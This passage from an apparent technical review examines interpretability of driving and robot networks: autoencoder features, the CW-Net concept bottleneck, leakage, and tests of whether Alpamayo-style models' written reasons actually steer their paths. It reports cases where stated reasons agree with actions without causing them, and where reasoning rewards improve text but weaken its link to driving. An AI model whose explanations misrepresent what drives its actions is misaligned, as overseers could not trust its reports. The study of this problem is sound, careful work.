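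Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gives mostly similar features. Ahmed and colleagues trained it twice and found 81 to 83 per cent of OpenVLA's named features in both runs, and Swann and colleagues consistently recovered the strongest features of one episode across several runs. Gagvani and colleagues used only one random start. These comparisons leave the robot's or car's own network unchanged. A new release of a driving network has new weights, so an engineer would have to find and test its features again, whereas k_ψ stays the same until someone edits it.

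Researchers disagree about whether features hold up in new scenes. Swann and colleagues classified 98 per cent of the features in one layer of π0.5 as memorised, meaning they responded to particular training scenes. In a version trained on more varied data, the share in the same layer was 95 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method, because Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of each frame into one vector. Using an autoencoder that processed each part of the frame separately, Ahmed's team found many features whose names stayed accurate on a task that was not in its training data. But *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a robot model's features separate cleanly, noting that a robot can complete its tasks without a general understanding of them.

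### What the autoencoder leaves out

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder for GTRS explained 99.5 per cent, but inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues tested an autoencoder that explained over 95 per cent of the variance but worked on activations averaged over the robot's planned movements. Inserting it cut the success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

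Explained variance can miss such losses because it gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the output depends on. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. One describes the scenery and has a variance of 99, and the other is the car's heading error and has a variance of 1. An autoencoder that reproduces the first and drops the second explains 99 per cent of the variance, but a controller that reads its output has zero gain on heading error.

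Researchers can avoid much of this loss by adding only the change they want to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec·(z′ − z)

The change is scaled back to the activation's original size, and whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce stays in x. Swann and colleagues steered their robots similarly, by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation. Gagvani and colleagues instead passed the reconstructed vector to the rest of the network, and do not report how accurate the reconstruction was.

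A control engineer could check for the loss directly by measuring the network's local gains for offset and heading in the same scene, first with the original activation and then with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the heading gain falls from 0.028 to 0.014 per metre, for example, half of the response to heading is missing from the features, even if the explained variance is high.

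## Can a network be built so that its readable signals decide its actions?

Engineers building a concept bottleneck choose a list of concepts first, whereas researchers using a sparse autoencoder have to interpret its features after finding them. The engineers train one layer of the network to output a value for each concept and give the later layers only those values. The lane keeper is an extreme case, since its formula receives only an offset and a heading error.

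### A planner that scores paths by concepts

CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network) is a concept bottleneck for driving, built by researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, introduced it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the final study in September 2026. They started with a trained trajectory scorer that works in four steps:

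h = H(s)

τ₁, …, τ_k = G(s)

z_i = E(h, τ_i)

r_i = R(z_i)

H encodes the scene s, and G proposes k candidate paths. E combines the scene with each path into a vector z_i, and the last layer, R, gives each path a reward for resembling human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward. The team trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour.

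Separate perception software converts the sensor data into s, which contains a list of road users, the map and the route. The planner receives s rather than camera images. CW-Net therefore explains the planning stage of a modular system, not a network that drives from pixels, although Kenny and colleagues say the method suits any pre-trained network.

CW-Net replaces R with two new layers:

c_i = C(z_i)

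r′_i = R′(c_i)

C is a concept classifier. Each value in c_i stands for a type of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A dashboard shows the values for the chosen path as percentages. The new reward layer R′ receives only these values.

Kenny and colleagues trained the two layers together and left H, G and E unchanged. C learned to match scenario labels. R′ learned to choose the same path as the original planner, using the loss −log(e^(r′_*) / Σ e^(r′_i)), where r′_* is the reward for that path. Because R′ learned from the original planner rather than a human driver, CW-Net also copies that planner's mistakes, as it should if it is to explain the planner's behavior.

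In the preprint's closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives, every driving measure stayed within 1 per cent of the original planner's. On average, the preprint's concept classifier found 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied (its recall), but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). For a concept that applies in 5 of every 100 scenes, these rates would mean about 4 correct detections and 13 false ones. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, training the concepts on 130 million examples made them accurate in a wide range of settings.

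### Three tests on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a real car, where an experienced safety driver could see the dashboard. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps.

In the first test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from the parked cars nearby and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car drove off. The original planner chose the path in this test, while the concept classifier ran alongside it. The concept value was therefore a probe reading, and the evidence linking it to the stopping comes from the driver's experiment of moving the car.

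In the second test, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with almost the same speed and concept curves. The distances between the curves with and without the cone were 1.6 and 1.12, compared with more than 200 for randomly chosen events. This rules out the cone as the cause. The result is consistent with the planner treating the place like training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but it does not show what in the scene made the planner do so.

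In the third test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

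Kenny and colleagues showed the three events to 120 people online to see whether they would draw the same conclusions. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

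The study shows that the explanations can correct a wrong belief, but in all three events the first belief was wrong and the concept reading was informative. At 23 per cent precision, a driver would also see many false detections, some with no effect on the car, and the study does not show how people would interpret them.

### True of the planner, but not of the road

An explanation can be faithful to the planner even when it misdescribes the road. In the phantom stop, "Approaching stopped vehicle" was false because the lane was empty. It could still correctly explain why the planner stopped the car, which an engineer needs to know to fix the planner.

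The concepts describe only the planner, which is one part of the car. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in the cyclist test the car braked because a rule overrode the planner. Anyone reading the dashboard would also need to know which system was in control.

A low concept value can also be ambiguous. The planner may be ignoring cyclists, or it may be responding to them in a way that the classifier, which misses 23 per cent of cases on average, does not detect. Kenny and colleagues could locate the fault because the perception software's list of objects contained the cyclist. A network that drives directly from camera images has no such list to compare with its concepts.

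Even inside the planner, the guarantee covers the concept values as a group, not the one with the highest percentage. If R′ is linear with weights w_m, the difference in reward between two paths is

r′_i − r′_j = Σ w_m·(c_im − c_jm)

so only the differences between the paths' concept values matter. In an invented example, "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.72 for a path that stops and 0.70 for one that drives on, with a weight of 1. "Close to another vehicle" is 0.30 and 0.35, with a weight of −2. The stopping path wins by 0.12, of which the first concept contributes 0.02 and the second 0.10. The dashboard would show 72 per cent for the stopped vehicle, but five-sixths of the preference for stopping would come from the other concept.

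An engineer could find which concept decided the choice by setting one concept to the same value for every candidate path, rerunning R′ and checking whether the choice changes. The calculation is small enough to repeat for every concept at every stop.

Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's resemblance to scenes with a stopped vehicle, but can't explain why the network represented the scene that way. They suggest combining the concepts with one of their earlier methods, which compares the scene with specific training examples. The concepts also don't explain how G generates paths, so they can't show why it failed to propose a good one.

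### What else a concept value can carry

A scenario label describes the scene, which is the same for every candidate path. If C output only the correct label, every path would receive the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The concept values must therefore differ from path to path. Some of the difference may fit the concept's name, since a path that speeds up towards a stopped car is more clearly "approaching" it than one that brakes. But the planner also has to steer. Turning the car by 0.6° on an empty road changes none of the three labels mentioned here, yet a good planner has to respond with a path that steers back. Either G proposes only such paths, or the concept values carry steering information not covered by their names.

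Researchers call such extra information leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it through mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A learned concept ĉ leaks information about the task y if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the true concept. In other words, the learned value predicts the right answer better than the concept itself could.

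In one experiment, networks learned two yes-or-no concepts and a task whose answer is yes if either concept is true. The networks minimised λ·L_c + L_y, where L_c is the concept error, L_y is the task error, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. With λ at 0.01, the network's value for the first concept followed the task's answer more closely than it followed the concept.

Low λ is one cause of leakage. Others are concept values that can hold more detail than a yes or no, a final layer too simple for the task, and a concept list that leaves out something the task needs. When Parisini and colleagues removed needed concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they trained.

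CW-Net has at least two of these features, since its values are graded and a list of scene types can't describe everything that makes one path better than another. Its results also suggest leakage. If the reward layer depended only on the named concepts, the driving should get worse when most detections are false, but it barely changed. This evidence is indirect, but leakage can be tested directly.

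Leakage usually helps the network, so good performance will not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer and measures how well they predict it. For CW-Net, an engineer could take scenes without cyclists, train a new reward layer on the cyclist value alone and count how often that layer picks the original planner's path. A count well above chance would mean that the cyclist value carries information about something other than cyclists.

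Engineers can also prevent leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and training the final layer separately, on the true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses these "hard" bottlenecks. They would severely restrict a trajectory scorer, because ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 possible combinations and any two paths with the same combination would tie. Rounding CW-Net's values and repeating the drive would show how much the planner depends on the finer differences.

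### Is some leakage worth having?

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal because people can rarely list every concept a task needs, so a network restricted to the list will perform badly.

He compared two networks that identify bird species from photographs, both with only 22 labelled concepts. The first chose the species from those concepts, with very little leakage, and was right 47.6 per cent of the time. The second could also use 500 unlabelled values and was right 73.3 per cent of the time. Both recognised the concepts about equally well.

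The second network could easily have learned to ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to its training loss that measures the task error when every concept is set to its true value. The network then learned to use corrected concepts, and its accuracy rose as he corrected more of them. Its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species also largely matched the first network's, with an average of 4.3 in common, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

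He concludes that both networks explain their answers only partly, so it makes sense to choose the more accurate one. This is persuasive for identifying birds. But he accepts that leakage may help a network learn shortcuts and may make corrections less effective in new conditions, and he leaves the shortcut problem aside because it affects all neural networks. Shortcuts and less effective corrections are the main concerns for a car. An unlabelled value that improves the score on familiar roads could encode the dashboard brake light from de Haan and colleagues' example, and the concept display would not show this.

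### Nineteen neurons

Another way to make a network readable is to make it small. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping network whose control part has 19 neurons. Convolutional layers first reduce the camera image to 32 features, and 253 connections carry these through the neurons to a steering command. The design is inspired by the nervous system of a roundworm.

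Each neuron follows a differential equation with a time constant, which sets how quickly its value responds. Control engineers use the same quantity to calculate lag. A simple lag with a time constant of T seconds delays a wave of frequency ω by the angle arctan(ωT). At the lane keeper's critical frequency of 0.93 radians per second, this is 5° if T is 0.1 s and 25° if T is 0.5 s. In a neural circuit policy, though, the time constant changes with the neuron's input, so its value in one scene does not give the lag in the next.

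Hasani claimed in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. The team's analysis found neurons that specialised in driving straight or in turning. The network also handled disturbances better than larger networks. An LSTM, a common type of network with memory, had the lowest error on recordings but did not drive properly when the researchers disturbed its input.

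Such an analysis is easier with few neurons, but still incomplete. The 32 inputs are unlabelled, and they come from convolutional layers that are as hard to read as PilotNet's. Someone may know that a neuron's activity rises in left turns without knowing whether it responds to the kerb, the horizon or a shadow. A neuron can also take part in several tasks, as in the earlier example of two neurons that hold three features. Even knowing what every part does would not guarantee a good stability margin, as with Doyle's regulator.

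The small size does have practical value, because an engineer can alter each of the 19 neurons and 253 connections in turn and drive the simulated car after each change. Nobody could do this with a network the size of Cinque. The control part is also no larger than the networks that Yin et al. and Yang et al. proved stable, although those networks had no memory and received physical quantities as inputs.

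### Giving the 32 inputs a picture

In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) tried to make the inputs readable as well. They replaced the convolutional layers with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the image from them. Theirs compresses 46,800 pixel values into 32 latents, which a 19-neuron circuit uses to steer. For each latent, the encoder also outputs a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the latent's value is for that image.

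To find out what a latent represents, their tool raises and lowers it by 2σ, redraws the image each time and marks where the two pictures differ most. A second network then labels the marked areas, for example as road or vehicle. The tool also measures the effect on steering:

I_j = (|ŷ⁻ − ŷ⁰| + |ŷ⁺ − ŷ⁰| + |ŷ⁺ − ŷ⁻|) / 3

Here ŷ⁰ is the normal steering command, and ŷ⁻ and ŷ⁺ are the commands after latent j has moved down or up.

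This "impact score" resembles a gain, but it takes absolute values, so it doesn't show which way the car steers. It also depends on σ. If steering changes by g for each unit of the latent, the score is 8σ|g|/3. Suppose two latents vary equally across the dataset. One describes lane position and has g = 4, and the encoder estimates it precisely (σ = 0.05). The other has g = 0.5 and a much less precise estimate (σ = 1). Their scores are 0.53 and 1.33, so the less precise latent ranks higher even though steering is eight times as sensitive to the lane-position latent.

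The picture can also make a latent seem better understood than it is. A label such as "road" shows which part of the image changes, but an engineer also needs to know whether the road moved sideways, turned or became darker. Redrawing the scene as seen from a car 0.2 m to one side and recording all 32 latents would relate them to the quantities the lane keeper uses.

The new network made larger errors than the 2020 design on held-out recordings, averaging 4.67 compared with 3.22. Bairouk and colleagues see this loss of accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. The size of the loss is uncertain because the errors varied by about 4 either way between test sets. The researchers tested the network only in open loop.

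### The case for a glass box

Bellone and colleagues argue generally for designs that people can read. A wrong decision can come from a faulty measurement, an approximation in the model, a situation nobody foresaw or a move to conditions outside the training data. Each cause needs a different repair, and in their view engineers can identify the cause only if they can fully explain the system. With a black box, engineers can only add more data and hope that the fault disappears.

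They concede that a car driven entirely by readable rules is probably impractical, because the rules may not capture the variety of real traffic. They propose a hybrid in which neural networks detect objects and readable rules make the high-level decisions, such as when to change lanes. For shuttles and delivery vehicles on limited routes, rules or simple models could handle more of the driving.

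The cyclist test supports part of this proposal. A rule stopped the car when the learned planner would have hit the rider. But the rule also hid the planner's fault, because every stop looked like a success from the driver's seat. Engineers of a hybrid system need to log each time the rules override the network, because a rising number of overrides could reveal a fault before it causes an error that the rules miss.

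A readable rule, such as openpilot's rule for following another vehicle, also depends on its inputs. If a network handles perception and a rule makes the decision, engineers can read the decision but still have to work out when the perception is wrong.

The main objection to hand-chosen concepts is that they limit what a network can learn from human drivers. A driver may slow down because a ball has rolled into the road, or because the car ahead is drifting within its lane. If no concept covers these cues, a hard bottleneck can't pass them on, and a soft one can do so only by encoding them in the values of other concepts. A longer list helps, but someone has to think of each concept and label examples of it. Features found without labels avoid that limit but have the interpretation problems already described.

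The objection is much weaker for keeping a lane than for driving in traffic. On a straight, empty road, the lane keeper needs only offset and heading error, so these two concepts are a complete list. Katz and colleagues' taxiing aircraft already worked this way, using a fixed rule to steer from a network's estimates of the two. Because the rule is fixed, it cannot learn to exploit hidden information in the estimates. The remaining unknown is how the estimates respond when the vehicle moves, which an engineer can measure in metres and radians. If a one-metre shift changes the estimated offset by only half a metre, the loop's real gain on offset is half the gain written in the rule.

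## Do a model's written reasons and on-screen objects explain its driving?

In CW-Net, a candidate path affects its reward only through the concept values. Most driving networks show people outputs that are less directly connected to the steering, such as lane lines on a screen or a sentence about slowing down for a pedestrian. These are the easiest of a network's signals to read because they are already pictures or words. Whether they explain the driving depends on how developers have connected them to the planner and how much the planner relies on that connection.

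### Lanes and objects on the screen

An auxiliary head is an extra output that developers train alongside the planner. It may draw lane lines, boxes around vehicles or a map of occupied space. There are two basic ways to connect one. In the first, the head and the planner merely share an encoder:

camera → encoder → planner → path

camera → encoder → lane head → lane lines → screen

In the second, the planner depends on the head:

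camera → encoder → lane head → lane lines → planner → path

An engineer can test whether the planner receives the lane lines by moving one 0.1 m sideways in software, after the head has produced it. The planned path can move if the planner receives the lines, and stays exactly the same if it doesn't. Some planners receive both the lane lines and the encoder's activations, so the engineer has to measure how far the path moves to see how much the lines matter.

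Unlike a probe, a head that predicts lane positions usually changes the encoder during training, even if the planner ignores the head. The activations therefore come to contain lane positions whether or not the planner needs them.

The lane lines in openpilot appear to follow the first arrangement. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside study from March 2026, the image encoder outputs lane lines, road edges and the vehicle ahead, and separately outputs 1,024 numbers for the steering policy. The lane lines are mainly for display. This agrees with comma.ai's release notes, which date the end of lane-line steering to version 0.8.15.

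However, the cruise-control rule in Chill mode does use the encoder's estimate of the vehicle ahead, together with radar. The on-screen marker for that vehicle can therefore show an input to the braking in Chill mode but not in Experimental mode.

A lane line drawn in the wrong place is still evidence about the driving, because the policy uses the same encoder's output and may be relying on the same error. But the policy could still steer correctly by using the kerb, and it could output the wrong curvature even when the lane is drawn perfectly.

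### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

A vision-language-action model for driving is a language model that accepts camera images and has an added output for the path. Many such models write a reason first. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that works in this order:

images and recent motion → written reason → path

Each item in the sequence can depend on everything before it. The language model writes about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Meanwhile, it reads the language model's stored activations for the images, the motion and the text.

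The path can therefore depend on the images both directly and through the sentence. The direct route is necessary because the sentence does not give the distance to the barriers, but it also allows the action expert to produce a path without using the sentence. Writing the sentence takes 70 of the model's 99 ms, a delay that would reduce the lane keeper's phase margin by almost 4°.

Nvidia first trained the model to imitate 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and the causes visible in the previous two seconds. It then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for good reasoning, which another model graded from 0 to 5, and one for agreement between the text and the path. A program measures agreement by converting the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and comparing them with the intended manoeuvre in the text. The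 agreement reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for a small version with half a billion weights.

| Training | Agreement | Reasoning grade | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
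| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, the model's written reasons described the road much better but matched the planned path less often, so judging a model by its explanations can be misleading. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the path corrected this. However, the score appears to use the same matching rule as the reward, and such a rule can accept a path that brakes for a pedestrian but not hard enough.

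Later versions keep the same basic design. Alpamayo 2 Super, from 2026, joins a language model with 32 billion weights to an action expert with 2 billion. Nvidia reports separate scores for the model's paths and its reasoning, but does not report whether the two agree.

Training on written reasons seems to improve the driving. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from Alpamayo-R1 had an average error of 0.868 m, compared with 0.994 m for the same model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without training on reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could learn to drive better from the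 reasons in its training data and still plan without relying on the reasons it writes. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that faster models in particular may keep the gain in performance but lose the faithfulness.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose someone adds a screen to the lane keeper that displays "steering right because the car is left of centre" whenever the offset y is positive. The message always agrees with the steering because both are calculated from y, but removing the screen would not change the steering.

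The camera image can play the same part in a driving model. If I is the image, T = g(I) the text and P = f(I, T) the path, a test of agreement compares T with P. The two can match perfectly even if f ignores T. To find out whether the text matters, an engineer has to keep the image and replace the text with a different one, T′:

change in path = f(I, T′) − f(I, T)

Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They call a model strictly faithful if the image affects the path only through the chain of written steps. They prove that every step in such a model must be consistent with the others, provided the judge of consistency makes no errors. Consistency is therefore necessary for strict faithfulness but not sufficient. Their definition is also stricter than driving requires, since a useful path has to take distances from the image.

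A model's written reasoning can be only loosely connected to the path it chooses. In a comparison of 200 responses from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, with a person judging the text, the paths often improved even when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

### Rewriting the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed and edited each model's own text before the model planned its path. Some edits removed the text or replaced it with meaningless symbols. Others changed the decision stated in the text, for example from passing a stopped truck on one side to passing it on the other.

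Any new wording might change a model's path, so they also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average distance in metres between the original and changed paths. ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the other models.

| Edit | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
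| Text deleted | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Decision negated | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

Alpamayo-1.5 gives the best evidence that the written reasons affect the driving. All three false decisions changed its path, by 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, and the end of the path moved by about 2 m. Yet deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A likely explanation is that a true sentence mostly repeats what the action expert already gets from the images, so deleting it has little effect, whereas a false sentence conflicts with the images.

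AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to false text. This is unsurprising for ORION, because its planner reads an internal vector rather than the written words. Alpamayo-R1 reacted most to the rewritten decision, next most to missing text, and little to the other two false decisions. Manalu and colleagues say the R1 version they tested was trained only by imitation, so the gains in agreement from reinforcement learning may not apply to it. They describe Alpamayo-1.5 as the same design with reinforcement learning added, which suggests that this training strengthened the link between the written reasons and the driving, although one pair of models can't prove it.

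These distances are unsigned, so a false instruction to stop would score the same whether it made the car travel 2 m further or stop 2 m sooner.

Manalu and colleagues checked whether the direction stated in the text matched the path in the unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. The comparison probably understates how well Alpamayo's text matches its driving, because the text often describes small moves within a lane, and on a bend the road's curve can determine which side the path ends on.

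AutoVLA shows that a model's text can agree with its path even when the text's meaning has little effect on the path. Its text and path agreed 93 per cent of the time, but on the same set of scenes, negating the written decision moved the path only 0.016 m more than paraphrasing it did. Someone who checked only agreement would trust AutoVLA's reasons over Alpamayo-1.5's, although Alpamayo-1.5's path depended more on what its text meant.

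*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged whichever inputs the researchers masked. The path of another model, OpenREAD, also stayed the same as long as the images were not masked. This test covered only one scene, so it is compatible with the average effect that Manalu and colleagues found over 349 events. The reasons could have had no effect in some of those events.

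Chembu and colleagues also used the prompt to tell the models that the scene had changed, for example that a light had turned red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of 1,000 cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34 per cent. Only 17 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's new paths changed meaningfully in the right direction.

### The right reason and too little braking

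The most useful evidence on safety comes from adding something the car should stop for. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes, at the point the driving car's front bumper would reach in half a second to two seconds. It changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any consistent difference in the network's plans must come from the object.

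When a pedestrian was in the way, the written reasons of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 nearly always changed to slowing or stopping for the pedestrian, but their planned paths usually braked too little. Even in the best case, with Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62 per cent of the plans were unsafe. The models improved nearly as much when scenes in which full braking could not have prevented a collision were left out. Similarly, Cercola and colleagues found that obstacles were easy to read from Alpamayo 1.5's activations, yet most of its paths hit them.

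Theodoridis and colleagues then swapped the texts between the original and edited scenes. Most of the improvement in safety came from seeing the object. Pairing a text about a pedestrian with images of an empty road had much less effect. But when the object was visible, the correct text led to fewer collisions than the text from the empty road. Both models still collided in most scenes even when given an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

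The two models also slowed by different amounts after writing similar reasons. Alpamayo 1.5 recognised that the pedestrian was standing in the lane in 60 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 56 per cent. After recognising the pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5 ended its plan 13.0 km/h slower than in the original scene, and Alpamayo 2 ended its plan 7.7 km/h slower. In control terms, Alpamayo 2 has a lower gain from the written decision to the braking, although part of the difference may come from the images, which also affect the plan directly.

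Developers can train a model so that its written reasons match its driving more closely. Foutter and colleagues built a critic that checks five links, from the scene description through the justification and decision to the path, and used its verdicts as a training reward. All five links were consistent in 61.4 per cent of about 20,000 German driving scenes, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded for path accuracy alone. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 m.

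The paper also reports that its model responded to inserted hazards, with matching text and path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. The rates were 7.6 and 4.6 per cent of 66 scenes, or about five scenes against three, which is too few to show a difference. The model's path responded appropriately, whatever the text, in 32 per cent of scenes, compared with 15 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. This is better evidence that it reacts to hazards more often. However, the two models differ in more than this reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

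A path can also change for reasons that don't appear in the model's written explanation. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes an experiment on 50 lane-change scenes in which researchers made a model's action decoder attend more to a chosen vehicle. As they strengthened the intervention, the path shifted steadily, usually towards that vehicle if it stayed ahead. The written reason stayed identical, and could not have changed, because the intervention acted only on the decoder. The experiment still shows that the same logged reason can accompany quite different paths.

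### What a written trace is good for

Written reasons can help engineers sort failures, even if they only partly determine the path. In the tests with an inserted car, Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving. With pedestrians, the text was usually right but the braking was too weak. The failures with the car suggest a fault in how the model judges motion, while those with pedestrians suggest a fault in turning the decision into a path.

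This sorting gives engineers a hypothesis they can test by repairing the model. Theodoridis and colleagues tested one on ReCogDrive, another model that barely reacted to the inserted objects. They left the language model unchanged and retrained only the part that produces the path, using edited scenes with braking as the target. Seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before retraining and by 41.4 points after, so the language model had probably already encoded the obstacle.

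Searching logs is an even less demanding use. A developer who wants every drive with a pedestrian near a crossing needs text that describes the road accurately, whether or not it influenced the steering. Nvidia suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super's outputs to find particular manoeuvres, collect difficult cases and propose labels for new recordings. The model can also draw a box around each object it mentions, so a reviewer can check that the object exists.

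This use requires accurate text, and driving models can be poor at explaining causes. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 36.9 per cent of Chembu and colleagues' questions about what affects the car and what would happen if that changed, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. A general-purpose model from the family Alpamayo-1.5 was built on scored 70.6 per cent. A developer labelling causes might therefore do better with a separate model that has not been trained to drive.

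Engineers can test which object influenced a particular path without relying on the model's written reasons. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a method that erases one object at a time from the image, runs Alpamayo 1 again and compares the shift in its path with the ordinary variation between its plans. Manalu and colleagues erased the objects cited in models' written reasons. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's written decision changed from moving right to moving left, but its planned path barely changed.

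## Does the network signal that it is about to fail?

After a drive, engineers can study a plan by erasing an object or rewriting a reason. A car on the road also needs a warning before a plan goes wrong, early enough for a driver or another system to take over.

### Alarms in a conventional controller

Control engineers get warnings of failure from residuals, the differences between measured and predicted motion. A torque controller like openpilot's predicts a lateral acceleration for each torque command. Suppose sensor noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², and the software checks it 20 times a second. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next, a threshold of 0.20 m/s² (four standard deviations) causes a false alarm about every 13 minutes, and a threshold of 0.25 m/s² about every 24 hours of driving. The engineer can therefore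 set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate from the noise alone, before anything has failed.

A threshold on single readings is slow to detect small faults. If a worn part shifts the residual by 0.05 m/s², the 0.25 m/s² threshold takes about 26 minutes on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative test is much faster:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(g(e_t) / f(e_t)))

Here e_t is the latest residual, f is its probability density in normal operation, and g is its density with the fault. Each reading that fits the fault better than normal operation raises S, and an alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With false alarms no more frequent than before, this test detects the same shift in about 1.4 s. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to the errors of a model that forecasts road users' movements. The car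 can measure these errors a moment after each forecast.

Calculating a residual requires a prediction of the right answer. Engineers can use physics to predict how the steering should respond to a request, but no equation gives the right path through a junction. If a network steers towards a parked lorry and the car follows its request exactly, every residual in the torque controller stays close to zero.

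### What can stand in for a residual

Researchers therefore look for other quantities that rise when a network is likely to be wrong. One is a spread that the network predicts for itself. It outputs a standard deviation σ alongside its answer μ, and training minimises

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is what the human driver did. The second term makes a large error costly unless σ is also large, and the first term penalises a σ that is larger than necessary. If errors in a certain kind of scene are typically 0.2 m, the loss is lowest when σ is 0.2 m.

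openpilot's network has outputs of this kind. In comma.ai's public code, the points of the predicted path come with standard deviations. Other outputs give the probability that the driver will brake, accelerate or override the steering within set times of up to ten seconds. These probabilities concern the driver's behaviour, which is only loosely related to danger. A driver may take over simply to leave the motorway, and may not take over at all if they have not noticed a stopped lorry.

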